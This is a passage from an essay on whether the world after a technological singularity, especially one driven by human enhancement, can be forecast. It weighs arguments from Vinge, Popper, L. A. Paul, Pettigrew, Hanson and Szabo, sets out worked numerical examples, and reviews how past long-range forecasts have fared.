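The medical cases can be ranked by how much each person's endorsement should count. The drinkers who sought treatment wanted weaker cravings beforehand and could stop taking the drug, so if they were still glad afterwards, their endorsement would count for a great deal. Mr. B. had asked for relief from his illness, but he could approve of his love of Johnny Cash only after the electrodes had produced it. His approval would be more convincing if he also expressed it when the battery was flat. The patients who gambled away their savings fail the test by their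 own account. Endorsement from a person at the end of Sotala's path would count for the least, even though it might be warmer than any of the others.

If parents chose their children's desires before birth, the children would have no earlier selves to be compared with. They could judge the choice only by standards it had helped form. Their approval would mean something only if their parents had left them able to be dissatisfied with the choice.

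## Whether the world afterwards can be predicted

Anyone who calls a singularity friendly is making a forecast about people with new abilities and perhaps new desires. There are four arguments that nobody can make such a forecast, and writers often treat them as one. Vinge's argument is about minds more intelligent than the forecaster. The argument from the philosopher Karl Popper is about discoveries nobody has made yet, and the one from the philosopher L. A. Paul is about experiences that change what a person wants. The fourth is about people who can choose their own aims.

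### Minds more intelligent than the forecaster

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He thought people would have to discard their existing models at the singularity. The reasoning is that anyone who could work out exactly what a much more intelligent mind would think of next would already be that intelligent.

He made a milder claim five years later, in an email debate collected in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", but that he still liked to speculate about what would follow. Robin Hanson replied in *Singularity* (1998) that it was hard to object much to that.

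Vinge also agreed that someone who became more than human would see the singularity more as a horizon, which moves back as a traveller approaches. Enhanced people would make forecasts too, and each generation might foresee the next fairly well. Vinge still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. He doubted that a person's identity would survive so large a change. It would be odd to describe a child as an enhanced embryo, even though the child grew from one.

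*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next chess move, but he confidently expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can still expect to arrive.

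Chess ratings turn this into a formula. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and the formula contains nothing about how either person plays.

This forecast assumes that both players want to win. If there is a 50% chance that the stronger player will lose on purpose, that player's expected score falls to about 0.45, and the forecaster can no longer favour them. Even an 800-point lead would raise the score only to about 0.495, half of the usual 0.99. Greater ability makes the result depend more on the player's aim, so it helps only a forecaster who knows that aim.

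Bostrom based a theory of the future on this point, in a comment reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). He argued that people with very advanced technology could make the world fit their values, so each plausible set of values leads towards a particular kind of world. To predict the outcome, we would mainly need to know which values those people will have. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would keep its most basic values, but he allowed that human psychology might work differently, so his theory is least secure for enhanced humans.

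A forecaster can get some things right about minds far more intelligent than its own. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate, pointed out that butterflies successfully treat people as possible threats, and that lice and cockroaches live off us without understanding us at all. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998), Hanson added that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. Humans can, so someone could probably explain a new kind of mind to us, at least in outline.

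### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Popper's argument, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper supports the second step by arguing that anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. He was mainly attacking Marxism, but, as Mises Wire notes, his argument does not depend on any Marxist doctrine. If the argument works, it counts equally against a confident forecast of a friendly singularity.

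The argument does not depend on greater intelligence, so it applies as much to 1850 as to 2050. It also rules out less than it first seems to, because people can know roughly what a discovery will do without knowing its content. For example, Gwern estimated the largest gain from embryo selection using how much variance common genetic variants explain, without needing to know which variants they were.

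Existing knowledge can also show what future discoveries will not achieve. One of the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, apparently by the physicist Michael Nielsen, gives an example from 1982. Two groups of researchers used only physics available since the 1920s to prove that no device, including any not yet designed, can copy an unknown quantum state.

Popper accepted limited predictions of this sort, and thought economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. His argument is a strong objection to forecasting the next century in detail, but a weak one to a claim such as "if embryo selection stays expensive, rich families will use it more".

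### Experiences that change the person who judges them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul considers choices such as whether to have a child. She argues that people cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, so they cannot say how much they will value it. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about. Someone who now prefers freedom may later put the child first, and it is unclear which preference should guide the decision. Strong enhancement would raise both problems. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

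The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers another answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and argues that the person should choose by a weighted average of those values.

Suppose a woman is considering an implant that would greatly improve her mathematics and change her interests. On a scale from 0 to 100, she now values her present life at 70 and the enhanced life at 40. If she had the implant, she would value the enhanced life at 90. If she refused it, her values would stay as they are. Let w be the weight of her present self, and 1 − w the weight of her future self. Then

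value of refusing = 70w + 70(1 − w) = 70

value of the implant = 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w

With equal weights, the implant scores 65 and she should refuse it. She should accept only if her present self has a weight below 0.4.

Pettigrew's method can also account for her ignorance. If there is a one-in-five chance that her enhanced self would value the new life at only 30, the expected figure falls from 90 to 78. She should then accept only if w is below about 0.21. She could base the one-in-five estimate on what earlier patients report. Paul objects that she would then be choosing on other people's evidence instead of her own understanding of what matters to her.

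The larger difficulty is that somebody has to choose the weights and put both selves' values on a single scale. An implant that edited desires could skew the average. If it made her value the enhanced life at 1,000, the average would favour the implant unless her present self had a weight of about 0.97 or more. She could reasonably give less weight to a future self whose enthusiasm was manufactured, but averaging does not require this. Pettigrew discusses a related problem with nudges, policies that steer people towards a choice without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

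Paul's argument is about how to value a future, not how to forecast it. Statisticians can predict how many new parents will cut their working hours, even if none of those parents could have imagined wanting to. Likewise, an observer might correctly predict that enhanced people will be content, but someone considering enhancement could not tell from that prediction whether to welcome their contentment.

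### When the aims themselves can change

A forecaster can predict that a strong chess player will beat a weak one without predicting the moves, because the strong player will keep trying to win. If people can edit what they want, forecasters no longer have a fixed goal on which to base this kind of prediction.

Suppose that the enhanced people who lead a society always get what they want, but that each year there is a 2% chance that their main aim changes. The chance that they still have their original aim is 82% after ten years and 36% after fifty. Even a forecaster who knew their present aim perfectly could not confidently predict what they would bring about in fifty years.

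Gandhi's refusal of the pill suggests a partial reply, that people would protect the aims they care about most. But small edits to their aims can add up, so they may protect little besides a parent's love for a child.

A better reply is that very different aims require some of the same things. Someone who wants to compose music and someone who wants to build telescopes both need energy, materials and protection from attack. Bostrom made this argument in 2012 about intelligent agents of any kind. On this argument, a forecaster who doesn't know what enhanced people will use resources for can still expect them to seek resources.

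### Competition and physical limits

Hanson thinks we can use economics to predict a good deal about the world after a singularity. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks. The claim that forecasting fails beyond some special date is much stronger. In another message that month, Hanson added that just because one person cannot think of a way to predict something does not mean that nobody can.

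Hanson uses past changes in economic growth as a guide. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold and then 60-fold. He says the next change may be as dramatic, and a speedup within that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, but the forecast can be tested against events.

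Hanson's case for gradual change in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes an early attempt at human enhancement. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect. His team would build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concludes that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community. He expects information to leak between competitors, which would limit any one group's lead. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because the loop of self-improvement was too weak, so a stronger one might succeed.

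Bostrom expected economic reasoning to help predict how several independent groups would behave, but suspected that there might be just one. A single world power would have no competitors, so it could ignore efficiency for as long as it liked. Economic models also usually take people's preferences as given, so they provide little help in predicting what new preferences enhanced people would have.

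Physical limits don't depend on anyone's preferences, so we can be sure that exponential growth in the use of physical resources will stop, though we can't say when. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that every growth curve must eventually flatten. If nothing travels faster than light, the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. At 3% a year, the use of any physical resource would multiply by 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 6,200 years.

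Szabo also objects that unpredictability is common. Nobody can forecast share prices or weather far ahead in detail, so by Vinge's definition the stock market is already a continuous singularity. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw how sexual customs would change within twenty years.

Whether this answers Vinge depends on what kind of unpredictability he meant. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 7 July 2050, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. If the world after a singularity is unpredictable only in that way, Szabo is right, and people can plan for it as they plan for the weather. If we cannot give a range even for something as basic as the number of people alive, that world would be much harder to predict than the weather. Vinge's milder wording of 1998 fits the first reading better.

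### Which forecasts survive

The arguments do most damage to forecasts that depend on what people happen to value.

| Subject | Example of a forecast | How well it should hold | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | No signal will travel faster than light | Very well | An error in present physics |
| Resource needs | Enhanced people will want energy and security | Well | Aims that need very little |
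| Selection | Ways of life that reproduce more will spread | Fairly well | Children who choose other aims, or a power that controls reproduction |
| Institutions | Countries will still hold elections | Poorly | New abilities, wealth or rulers |
| Tastes | People will still enjoy Schubert | Poorly | New senses and edited desires |
| Ideals | People will still believe in equality | Poorly | New experiences and edited desires |

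Selection can spread an aim only if children tend to inherit it from their parents. Suppose that 1% of people want large families and have three surviving children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all the children inherit their parents' wish, the group grows by half in each generation and makes up 37% of the population after ten. But if only 60% of the children keep the wish, the group shrinks by 10% in each generation, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The group grows only if more than two-thirds of the children keep the wish. If the children could edit their desires, that proportion would be partly up to them, and the forecast would be much less certain.

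These results are not encouraging for a friendly singularity. We can be fairly confident that powerful people will want resources, but much less confident that they will believe in sharing them. The safety of unenhanced people would be easier to predict if it depended on something the enhanced needed from them, or on power that unenhanced people kept.

### How well long-range forecasts have done

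The record of ordinary forecasting supports a similar division. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The projection was close because population changes slowly and errors for different countries partly cancelled out.

Technology is harder to predict. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that expert judges considered fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communications succeeded, because steady trends in hardware made them easier. But forecasts based on trends can also fail. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers check the predictions for 2019 that Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999, and they judged more than half plainly wrong.

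Politics may be even harder to predict. Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts and reported in 2005 that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. In a 2023 study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, he and his colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

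Economists have often been too pessimistic about growth. In an essay described by Econlib, the economist Robert Fogel recalled his colleague Simon Kuznets saying that economists in 1850, and again at the end of that century, thought recent progress had been too great to continue. Kuznets said science-fiction writers had come closest to predicting what happened. This is weak support for today's futurists, since it is easy to pick out the successful stories afterwards.

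We can already check one forecast about enhancement. In 1998, a contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued that germline therapy would create a genetic upper class only if it spread much more slowly than a human generation, a pace the contributor thought "highly unlikely". IVF, which any such therapy would need, has spread about that slowly in the United States.

All these forecasts were about people with ordinary minds, who mostly went on wanting ordinary things. Forecasts about enhanced people will probably be less accurate, but nobody can say by how much.

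### Caution and reversible steps

If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then, as Bostrom pointed out, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Nobody would have a reason for caution either, because waiting would be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. The case for caution needs at least one forecast, such as that some mistakes would be permanent. Waiting also has drawbacks, because enhanced researchers might have cured diseases in the meantime and AI might arrive first.

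Partial ignorance gives a better argument for steps that people can reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth avoiding an irreversible decision if more information will arrive later. Suppose that an enhancement is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that reversing it leaves a total loss of 2. If nobody can reverse it, its expected value is 0. If people reverse it whenever it turns out badly, the expected value is

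0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4

This assumes that they notice when it has turned out badly. If they recognise and reverse only a share q of the bad cases, the expected value falls to 4q. An edit that made everyone approve of the result would reduce q to zero, so the ability to reverse it would be worth nothing.

The argument therefore favours drugs and removable implants over permanent changes, and changes to ability over changes to desire. It is harder to apply to germline methods. A government could stop a programme after the first thousand births, but it could not undo the changes to those children. It would also have to wait for them to grow up to judge the results, so two cautious rounds would take about half a century.

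Vinge doubted anyone would wait so long, because he thought each advance would offer too great a competitive advantage for laws to prevent it. He believed people could still influence how the change began, though it might not be clear which push was the right one, as with starting an avalanche.
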